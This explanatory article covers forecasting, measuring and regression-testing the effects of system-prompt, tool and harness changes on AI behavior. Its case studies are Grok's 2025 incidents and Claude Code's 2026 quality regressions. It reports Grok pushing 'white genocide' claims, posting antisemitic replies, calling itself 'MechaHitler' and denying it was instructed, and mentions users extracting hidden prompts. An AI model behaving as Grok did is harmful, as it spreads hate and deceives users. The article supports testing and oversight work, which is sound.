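# Forecasting how changes to system prompts, tools and context alter AI behavior before release

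## What a configuration change is and what it means to forecast its effect

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is, and a released version normally keeps the same weights. A company that builds a product on the model writes instructions that come before every conversation, connects the model to tools, picks settings and builds the software that ties these together. Everything outside the weights that shapes the model's behavior is its configuration. Companies edit configurations far more often than they train models, and an edit may be a single word. The practical question is how well a company can predict an edit's effect on the model's answers before releasing it to users.

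### The parts of a configuration

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The developer also supplies a description of each tool the model can use, such as a web search or a way to run programs. The description gives the tool's name, the inputs it takes and when to use it. The model reads all this as text, so rewording a tool description changes its instructions just as rewording the system prompt does. The tool descriptions can also be much longer than the system prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared two versions of Anthropic's coding assistant, found changes to both the system prompt and the tool text, and counted 169 lines of the former and 851 of the latter in the newer version.

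The model also receives the context of the particular conversation, which consists of documents the software has fetched (such as a help-center article or a code file) and earlier turns, which the model rereads each time it answers. Settings also affect its behavior. Reasoning effort, for example, controls how much intermediate working the model does before it replies. The harness is the software that assembles the prompt, runs the tools and manages the history. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an "agent", a model that acts over many steps with tools, means evaluating the harness and the model together.

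An edit to a system prompt can be as small as moving a comma or as large as adding a section. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains six versions of the core prompt that one small model receives in the Claude apps, dated from October 15, 2025 to November 9, 2026. Three of the six fall within the final five weeks. In January 2026 Anthropic moved one comma in a sentence about how often to ask the user questions. In October 2026 it changed "the fastest model" to "a fast model", presumably because a newer Haiku was out. Between those two revisions, it added a section on medicines. Under this section, the model should give a dose for a child only from the product's label, which it can find by web search or get from the user. Otherwise it should refer the person to a pharmacist or doctor.

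Most people would guess that the comma has no effect. The medicine rule's effect is harder to predict. It should reduce how often the model gives children's doses from memory, but it might also make the model more hesitant with adults, and the new section includes a separate instruction to give adults the standard dose as usual. The rule's effect also depends on whether web search is on, because without it the model can't look up a label. The same edit can therefore have different effects in different configurations.

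Outsiders see only part of a model's configuration. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page listed 29 dated prompts for 17 models in August 2026, going back to July 2024. According to the page's current text, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which applies in some chats with web search off, and other chats use versions it does not publish. The programmer Simon Willison tried to recover some of the rest by asking Claude. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), he got a list of 23 tools whose descriptions Anthropic had not released. Later, in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he had a newer model describe blocks of instructions that the software adds to the core prompt depending on which features are on. Both results are models' reports about their own context, so they are useful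 leads but not proof.

Many published edits are also released together with a new model, which makes the effects of the edits hard to isolate. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the system prompts of two successive models. The older prompt told the model to make one tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one only tells it to make as many calls as a good answer needs. If the newer model searches more or less, comparing the two products can't show whether the new instruction or the new weights caused the change. The Haiku revisions avoid this problem because the model stayed the same.

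### Behavior rates and the effect of an edit

A model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. It produces a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws one at random, then repeats the process for the word after. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely words. So the answer to "does the assistant refuse this request?" is often a behavior rate, the share of sampled responses that show the behavior, rather than a yes or no.

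Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. He put 876 such requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). A second language model, the judge, labeled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely word, 5 to 12 percent of requests changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic and partly to inconsistency in the judge. The results also varied with the choice of judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with changing labels was 32 percent with one judge and 27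 percent with another. A measured rate therefore depends on the model, its settings and the judge. The models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the much larger models in today's products, but those models also need to be measured over several runs.

The instability also differed by topic, with responses varying most on requests about copyrighted text and hardly at all on requests about self-harm. A small prompt edit would probably have most of its effect on the requests with unstable responses too, though Larsen did not test this.

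The effect of an edit is the rate of a behavior after the change minus the rate before it, measured on the same inputs. Suppose a shop's support assistant refuses 8 of 100 customer requests. The team adds a line to the system prompt, runs the same 100 requests again, and counts 14 refusals. The measured effect is 14 percent minus 8 percent, or 6 percentage points. If that effect is real, a customer who makes ten unrelated requests would have a 78 percent chance of at least one refusal, up from 57 percent.

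But is it real? Imagine that the new line did nothing and that the true refusal rate was 11 percent all along. Two separate batches of 100 would still differ by six refusals or more about one time in five, through luck alone. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two rates gives

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 100 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 100) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. Roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate make a 95 percent range from about −3 to +15 points. The team can't rule out that the edit left refusals unchanged, or even reduced them slightly, and it can't rule out that it more than doubled them.

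That calculation treats the two batches as unrelated. Since the requests were the same both times, the team can learn more by checking which outcomes changed. If six requests went from an answer to a refusal and none went the other way, the evidence that the new line increases refusals is fairly strong. If thirteen went from an answer to a refusal and seven from a refusal to an answer, the totals are the same but the evidence is much weaker. The second pattern also shows that an edit can change what happens to many individual customers while barely changing the overall rate.

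Larger effects take fewer samples to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B, while explaining a short script, misstated the range of numbers that one function could return. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Thirty samples are plenty to establish a drop of 83 percentage points. Anthropic similarly advises teams that build agents that small samples are enough early on, when changes tend to have big effects, but that a mature product needs larger test sets to detect smaller ones.

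### Forecasting, measuring and ablating

People can mean three different things when they say they know what an edit does.

A forecast is a prediction of an edit's effect, made before anyone runs the edit on the cases in question. It might come from an engineer's hunch, from the model when someone asks it, or from a separate program trained for the purpose. Willison made a casual forecast when he read a prompt containing a sample reply about a skateboarding axolotl and wondered whether the model would now be slightly more likely to think of axolotls. Someone could turn this into a proper forecast by naming a behavior (mentioning axolotls unprompted), a set of inputs, and an expected change in how often the behavior occurs.

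Measurement means running the old and new configurations on a sample and counting the results, as the support team did. A regression test is a form of measurement in which a team runs a fixed set of cases before and after each change to see whether anything got worse. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends regression tests for prompt tweaks, changes to tool definitions and model upgrades, and advises tracking pass rates over many runs because single runs are noisy. Measurement still extrapolates from the sampled cases to the ones future users will bring, but it is based on observed behavior under the new configuration, and a forecast is not.

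Investigators use ablation after they have seen a behavior and want to find its cause. They remove one part of the configuration, run the rest and look at what changes. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues collected, a model invented a file name to call a tool. They traced this to a system-prompt rule to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone reading the rule would probably not expect it to cause invented file names. This example shows why forecasting is hard and why ablation is so useful once a problem is known.

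The same study separated prediction from measurement. Its predictors saw a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some could also inspect the model's internal state, but none could alter the prompt or the internals, because they could then have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result.

For short prompts and short answers, there is often little reason to forecast an edit's effect, because running the edit settles the matter. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits tested, at one or two dollars. Forecasting is more useful when running the edits is expensive, slow or impossible. A prompt with twenty optional lines has over a million possible versions. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a model keeps rewriting its own system prompt until a failing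 test passes, and cheap forecasts could be used to discard bad candidates before they are tested. An agent's run may take hours. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses will most likely be absent from a sample of 1,000. Some settings can't be reproduced, such as a customer's live database that the agent has already altered.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers score forecasts by running the edits on a test set and comparing the results with the predictions. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no forecasts that turn out right, but it can be misleadingly high. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) sampled a model's answers to an original and an edited prompt, recorded whether the most common answer had changed, and separately asked the model whether it would. They point out that if only 5 percent of edits change the answer, a forecaster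 who always replies "no change" is right 95 percent of the time without knowing anything about the particular edit. They therefore report skill, which is the score minus what a dummy predictor gets from the overall frequencies alone. When most edits have no effect, the dummy predictor always forecasts "no change", and a useful method has to score higher than that.

AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a random true case a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two edits change a behavior and the predictor gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while two harmless edits get 0.4 and 0.1. The real change ranks higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A forecaster who gives every edit the same probability gets 0.5, however rare real changes are. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Probabilities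 of 0.02 for every real change and 0.01 for everything else would earn a perfect score, yet they would mislead anyone who read them as actual probabilities.

When the predicted probability itself matters, researchers score its distance from the measured rate. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does this in training. A model states the probability of a behavior after an edit, and its reward depends on the squared gap between that probability and the rate in actual samples (the Brier score). Zeng and colleagues also use a squared gap, for questions about how often a feature will appear in a model's output. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would use certain built-in functions at 0.92. The measured rate was 0.20, so it scored 1 − 0.72², about 0.48. But that rate came from only five responses, one of which used the functions, and is compatible with a true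 rate anywhere from about 1 to about 70 percent. The forecast was too high anywhere in that range, but the size of the error is uncertain, and measured rates in such tests are often this imprecise.

A forecast may also give only the direction of change, up or down. This is still useful to developers, since a forecast that a line will raise refusals is enough reason to investigate further. But a forecast with the right direction can have a larger error than a forecast of no change. If the true effect for the support assistant is plus 6 points, a forecast of plus 15 is off by 9 points, while a forecast of no change is off by 6.

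Finally, a predictor's score depends on which edits the test includes. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behavior if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less, and they excluded everything in between. This gap keeps sampling noise from mislabeling edits. But the 6-point effect of the support assistant's new line would count as no change, and a predictor could get a perfect score on such a test while missing every effect of that size.

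## Two prompt changes to Grok that reached the public in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On X, the social network Musk also owns, anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a short reply. These replies are public, which is partly why journalists could follow the two incidents of 2025 so closely. In both cases, xAI blamed the instructions given to the model rather than the model itself.

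### May 2025: an edit that skipped review

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's reply bot. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the country's white farmers, in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so in reply to questions about the names of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. The reply about the salary didn't mention baseball. CNBC's reporters tried the bot and got similar answers. When they asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok denied it.

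The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI took more than a day to explain. It said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It also said that whoever made the change had circumvented the "existing code review process for prompt changes", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The explanation did not include the wording of the edit.

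In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had pushed the change thinking it would help, and that the company reverted it once users pointed it out.

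The May incident is therefore weak evidence about how hard forecasting is, because the edit bypassed the step at which someone might have made a forecast or run a test. A very small test would probably have caught the problem. If the edit had caused an off-topic reply only one time in ten, thirty questions about subjects such as baseball and television would have had about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of producing at least one. The true rate isn't public, but users and reporters easily found examples.

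### July 2025: retired instructions return

On July 7, at about 11 PM Pacific time, xAI updated code that runs before the Grok bot's model receives its text. The update added instructions the company had retired to that text, which xAI said it did not expect. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies that morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update. It said that no other service using a Grok model was affected.

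Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the company's statement, and an unofficial repost, *Groks instructies*, lists all eleven added instructions. Most are mundane, such as to mention any news related to the post, leave out links, admit to guessing, and reply in the language of the post. Others concern Grok's attitude. It was to be "maximally based" (internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions) and extremely skeptical of mainstream authority and media.

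To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations and other experiments. It named three lines as responsible:

- One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend" the politically correct.
- Another told it to pick up on a post's tone, context and language and to match them in its reply.
- The last told it to answer "just like a human", hold the reader's interest and avoid repeating what the original post already contains.

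xAI said these lines sometimes led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, which could mean giving unethical or controversial opinions. It said they also made Grok reinforce any leanings, including hate speech, that users had already brought out in a thread. xAI attributed only one effect to a single line, saying that the instruction about tone made Grok put consistency with the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

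This could happen because the bot reads the post it is answering together with the thread around it. Reflecting the tone of a friendly thread means answering a joke with a joke, but in a hateful thread the most literal way to obey is to join in. Refusing would break the tone, so the instruction discourages the model's usual way of avoiding such replies. The line about being engaging also encourages it to join in. Grok's own replies presumably made matters worse, since each one became part of the thread that the next reply had to match.

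Musk gave a shorter version of this account, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer also quotes him blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot. But Engadget reported that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which user manipulation doesn't explain as well.

xAI's findings are hard to check because the company gave no behavior rates. A reader of the statement can't tell how often the hateful replies appeared with all eleven instructions, how far the rate fell without the tone line, or whether xAI removed the three lines one at a time or together. If it only removed them together, one of them may have done nearly all the damage, or the harm may have come from the combination.

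### The lines the press blamed

Before xAI gave its explanation, most people had blamed the edits it made to its published prompt around the July 4 weekend. Fortune (2025) described an apparent shift to the right after xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". xAI also instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* judged that these two lines had likely contributed to the incident. People later noticed that xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line, which looked like an admission.

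xAI's statement does not blame either line. The lines it does blame came in through the code update, and Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the one about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The two sets of instructions are easy to confuse, since one allows politically incorrect claims and the other welcomes offending the politically correct. But they arrived on different days and by different routes, and only one of them was public.

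The "politically incorrect" line soon returned. *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, in The Decoder, quotes a revised prompt that again permits politically incorrect claims, but only if they rest on empirical evidence rather than anecdotes. xAI probably would not have restored the line if it thought the line had produced the Hitler posts. The published edits may still have added to the effect of the retired instructions, but xAI reported no test of that.

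The published edits do seem to have had a milder effect of their own. The New York Times asked Grok political questions at several points that summer, and The Decoder summarized the results. After the July 6 edit, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Anyone who read the edit could have forecast the overall direction, but probably not the exception on social questions.

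### Could a reader have predicted July?

To predict how Grok would behave on July 8, a forecaster would first have needed the prompt that ran that day. xAI said that before releasing changes it tests the whole bot, including its system prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X. But the prompt that ran on July 8 had eleven instructions that were not in the version xAI had reviewed, so even a perfect forecast based on the reviewed version would have been about a different bot from the one people were using.

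Checking the final prompt is a better way to handle this part of the problem than forecasting. A team can have its software save the full text sent to the model, after all the pieces are combined, and compare it with the approved version. This requires no insight into how the model will behave, and eleven unexpected instructions would have stood out immediately.

The statement does not make clear whether xAI ran its usual tests on the July 7 update. If it did, the tests covered the assembled prompt but missed the problem, perhaps because they included too few hostile threads. More varied test cases would fix that. If xAI did not run the tests, it was probably because the update looked like a change to code rather than to the bot's instructions. Requiring the tests for any change to the harness would fix that.

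Someone who read all eleven instructions in advance would probably have picked the lines about being "maximally based" and extremely skeptical as the most dangerous, but xAI named neither of them. Two of the three lines it did name are ordinary style advice that a company might give any social media bot. A careful reader who considered what it means to reflect the tone of an abusive thread could have predicted some echoing, but would have found it much harder to predict that the echoing would include praise for Hitler, or how often it would happen.

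Two experts who commented that week knew what Grok had posted but disagreed about whether a few lines in a prompt could have such an effect. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that the deleted "politically incorrect" line was the cause and thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. If xAI's account is right, he was correct to doubt that line but wrong to doubt that a prompt was responsible. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, said in Czopek's article that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Their comments are weak evidence of how well people judge the effects of prompt changes, and they don't test forecasting from the text, because neither man had seen the retired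 instructions.

xAI's explanation also doesn't refute Messing's point about training, because ablations on Grok can't show what a different model would have done with the same lines. A model trained on a lot of hateful material has more to draw on when an instruction tells it to match a hateful thread. The word "deprecated" suggests that the instructions had once been in use, and xAI did not mention any similar trouble from that time. If they had caused no harm then, that record would have wrongly reassured a forecaster.

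xAI's own findings came after the fact, when its engineers had the bad replies and the threads that set them off. Before the update nobody had those threads, or any particular reason to suspect the tone line. The investigation did produce something useful for later releases, though. xAI said that it simulated the triggering posts and threads to confirm its fix, and a company can keep such cases as a regression test.

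### What became of the promised remedies

After the May incident, xAI made three promises, according to Engadget and Kachwala's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* called the publication of the prompt, which allowed outsiders to examine it, "genuinely interesting".

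None of the three measures prevented the July incident. The public could not comment on the retired instructions because they weren't in the repository, which Willison says xAI updated by hand. He suggested that xAI publish new prompts automatically when it deploys them. That would help, but it might not have been enough in July. The published files are templates, as SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* notes, and other software completes them when the bot runs. If that software adds text, an up-to-date template will not contain it. The added review had a similar gap, since a check on edits to the prompt can miss an edit to the code that assembles it. As for monitoring, the bot stayed online for 16 hours, at least three of them after xAI had noticed the replies.

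After the July incident, xAI promised to publish the bot's new prompt. It also said that it had added monitoring tools and pre-release checks, but did not describe them. Later that month, xAI found that Grok 4, its newer model, searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. The model also looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion. For a while the repository worked as intended, and when xAI adjusted the prompt in response, Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit.

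xAI then appears to have stopped publishing prompt updates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, gives December 2025 as the repository's last update. Around the end of May 2026, SourcePulse, which tracks GitHub projects, showed no change in six months. It seems unlikely that xAI left its prompts alone all that time, because companies revise prompts so often. Even so, the index found published prompts at only two of the nine companies, xAI and Anthropic.

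Less is known about the other two promises. In its December safety framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it monitors Grok's public conversations on X and responds rapidly to risks. The version in force since June 30 (xAI, 2026) still includes alerts based on public comments on X. Neither passage mentions a round-the-clock team. The December framework also lists four items of information that xAI may publish, and system prompts are not among them.

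An incident in January 2026 gives some idea of how quickly xAI responds to problems it can see. The Future of Life Institute cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized or "nudifying" images per hour on X over a 24-hour period. No known prompt edit caused this, so it is evidence only about monitoring and response. On January 4, xAI warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On January 15, it announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people, but The Guardian then found that the separate Grok app could still make such images.

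## Claude Code in spring 2026 and what regression tests can catch

The edit that made Grok talk about South Africa skipped xAI's review, and xAI has not made clear what tests it ran before the July update. We can learn more about testing from the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, because Anthropic had tested all three changes that caused them.

Users began complaining in early March 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug in the code that manages conversation history, and one instruction in the system prompt. The model weights had not changed. The three causes affected different users at different times, so the complaints formed no clear pattern, and at first Anthropic struggled to tell them from the usual variation in feedback.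 Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems early on.

### Lower reasoning effort by default

At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic changed the default effort to medium. It expected slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks, as its tests had shown. A message in the product explained the change.

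Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector so people could switch back, but most stayed on medium effort. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default.

In this case the tests correctly showed a decline, and perhaps its size too. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It published no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether "slightly lower" meant a small loss on every task or a large loss on a few hard ones, which users would notice more.

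### Reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for an edit are available on later turns. Anthropic also stores the processed conversation in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's break, the cache has expired and the system must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (pieces of words) could spend a significant part of a usage limit on one message.

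On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this cost. When someone resumed a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to drop the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it dropped the reasoning again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their limits faster than expected.

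The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. Afterwards it gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code available, but not on Opus 4.6.

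Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that he had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. If many programmers work like this, the tests did not cover an everyday use of the product.

A test could have caught this bug without statistics by opening a session, moving the clock forward an hour, sending several messages and checking that the last request still contained the reasoning from every turn since the break. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to build such tests from real failures. The software records each model call and tool call in a failed run. Developers then run their new code at chosen points, and the recording supplies everything else. On six recorded failures, a full replay made no model calls and gave identical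 results 20 times out of 20. This works for faults in the harness, but it can't replace sampling when the prompt changes, because the recorded answers were responses to the old prompt.

### The length limit

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. To shorten its output without harming the code, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic expected this to work. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on April 16.

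While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after releasing it.

This result is useful, but Anthropic did not give the number of tasks, the starting score or the number of other evaluations it ran, or say whether 3% means percentage points. If it ran twenty evaluations that the line did not affect, on average one would show a "significant" change at the 5% level by chance. The matching drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. A real drop is also plausible because Anthropic writes that the model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Someone who knew that could have forecast some loss on hard tasks, but probably not its size.

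The outside evidence is consistent with Anthropic's account but doesn't distinguish between the three causes. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort, lost reasoning or a word limit could each have caused these changes. InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who found brevity instructions still in the prompt after their announced removal and got better results with a workaround that counteracted them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five problems at once, and only one person reported on it.

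### Why one failed case is not a failed test

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) made an early case that a newly failing test does not reliably point to a bug with language models, as it does in ordinary software. They ran four fixed prompts on five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label online comments as toxic or not. Accuracy fell in 59 percent of the comparisons between versions. Even when accuracy rose, the new version almost always got some previously correct labels wrong. One update raised a prompt's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points but made 1.8 percent of its previously correct labels wrong.

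Blocking every release that introduces a newly wrong answer would stop almost all releases, but checking only the total score would hide which users got worse results. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed testing groups of similar cases, which they call slices, and allowing for randomness in the answers. They also wanted developers to record the prompt and model versions together. One model update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with a simple prompt but raised it by 5.1 points with a prompt that included two worked examples, so the best prompt for one model may not be the best for the next. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

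### Choosing, running and grading the cases

The first step is to choose the test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set that covers the product's main uses and known failures. It also recommends rerunning the set whenever the model, the prompt templates, the method for ranking retrieved documents or much of the document collection changes. For Claude Code, the set should now include long sessions with breaks.

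The cases should also test behavior that the prompt never mentions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements across three tasks, including one to warn about the weather when giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. Models often met the unstated requirements anyway, but less reliably. When the researchers switched to a newer version of the same model, 5.9 percent of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20 points, almost twice the share of stated ones. These losses are easy to miss because developers are unlikely to test for requirements they never thought to write down.

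Next the team runs the old and new configurations several times on each case, with all other settings the same. It helps to compare the old version with itself first, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The difference should be about zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change is only noise. As in Larsen's tests of refusals, some noise remains even at temperature zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a small Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions with the same command, and 1.3 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed because the changes in each direction canceled out.

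Regression tests need separate runs at each reasoning setting, because a company that tests only at high effort doesn't know how the model will behave for users at medium. Kaplan deliberately changed a small reasoning model's behavior by training it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This training changed the model's weights, though, and a prompt edit might not have the same effect.

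Grading is simple when a program can check the result, for example by running the code the model wrote. Otherwise, teams often use a model as the judge. Yang and colleagues compared their model judges with people and found 95.6 percent agreement. A judge's errors matter less in a before-and-after comparison than in a single score, and Kaplan argues that steady biases cancel out. They cancel only if the edit doesn't change the trait the judge is biased about. A judge that favors long answers would give lower scores to answers written under a length limit, even if they were no worse.

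### How many runs a 3-point drop takes

Suppose a coding assistant solves 80 percent of tasks and a new line in its prompt lowers that to 77 percent. The team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80 percent power. It also accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it runs each version on a separate random sample of tasks, the number of runs it needs per version is

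n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The 1.96 is how many standard errors from zero a result must be to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80 percent power. The middle term is the random variation in the two pass rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, a drop half as large takes about four times as many runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent would take only about 290 runs per version.

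As with the support assistant's 100 requests, it is more efficient to run both versions on the same tasks and look at which results changed. The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947, using only the cases where two results disagree, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to language models. If 10 percent of the tasks come out differently, a 3-point drop means that the new version fails 6.5 percent of tasks the old one solved, and solves 3.5 percent that the old one failed. The number of tasks is then

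n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870.

Among 870 tasks, the team should expect about 57 that passed before the edit to fail after it, and about 30 that failed before to pass. If the edit had no effect, these 87 changes would split roughly evenly, and a gap this wide would appear less than one time in a hundred. Kübler and colleagues test only for a decline, which lowers the required number of tasks to about 690.

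How much pairing saves depends on how often the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 20 percent of tasks, the team needs about 1,700 tasks. If the two results on each task were unrelated, the versions would disagree on about 34 percent of tasks, and pairing would save nothing.

Many test sets are far smaller than this. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult tasks in several versions of Claude Code. The older release solved 34 tasks, and three runs of a release from a year later solved 35 or 36. The 95 percent confidence interval for the older release's success rate is 61 to 86 percent. This is good evidence against a huge difference, but a 3-point difference is little more than one task out of 45. If two versions had different results on 10 percent of the tasks, they would differ on only four or five, and even five losses with no gains would not be significant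 in an exact two-sided McNemar's test. At the same rate of disagreement, a set of 500 tasks would detect a 3-point drop a little over half the time.

Good tasks take a lot of work to write, so a team may prefer to run each one more often. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that allows for this. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck in which tasks the team chose. If the variation per task is v for the choice of tasks and w for the randomness of the answers, then K runs per task reduce the total to v + w/K. Suppose v is 0.02 and w is 0.08, which gives the 0.10 in the calculation above. Running each task four times on each version lowers the total to 0.04, so the team needs about 350 tasks instead of 870. That takes about 1,400 runs per version, though, so the team writes fewer tasks but uses more computing.

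Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers was usually the larger source of noise in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models with one answer per problem can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A prompt edit doesn't change the model, so the two versions should be more alike than two different models, and averaging may help even more.

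Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing test cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a benchmark of about 12,000 questions ten times with some added randomness, then dropped the questions whose result never varied. This nearly halved the benchmark, but the remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 changes that appeared when they compressed the model. The method suits compression because compression resembles adding a little noise. It is riskier for bigger changes. Ma and colleagues found that repeated sampling had shown no variation in 64 percent of the answers that went wrong after a model update. A new instruction might also change answers that were completely stable before.

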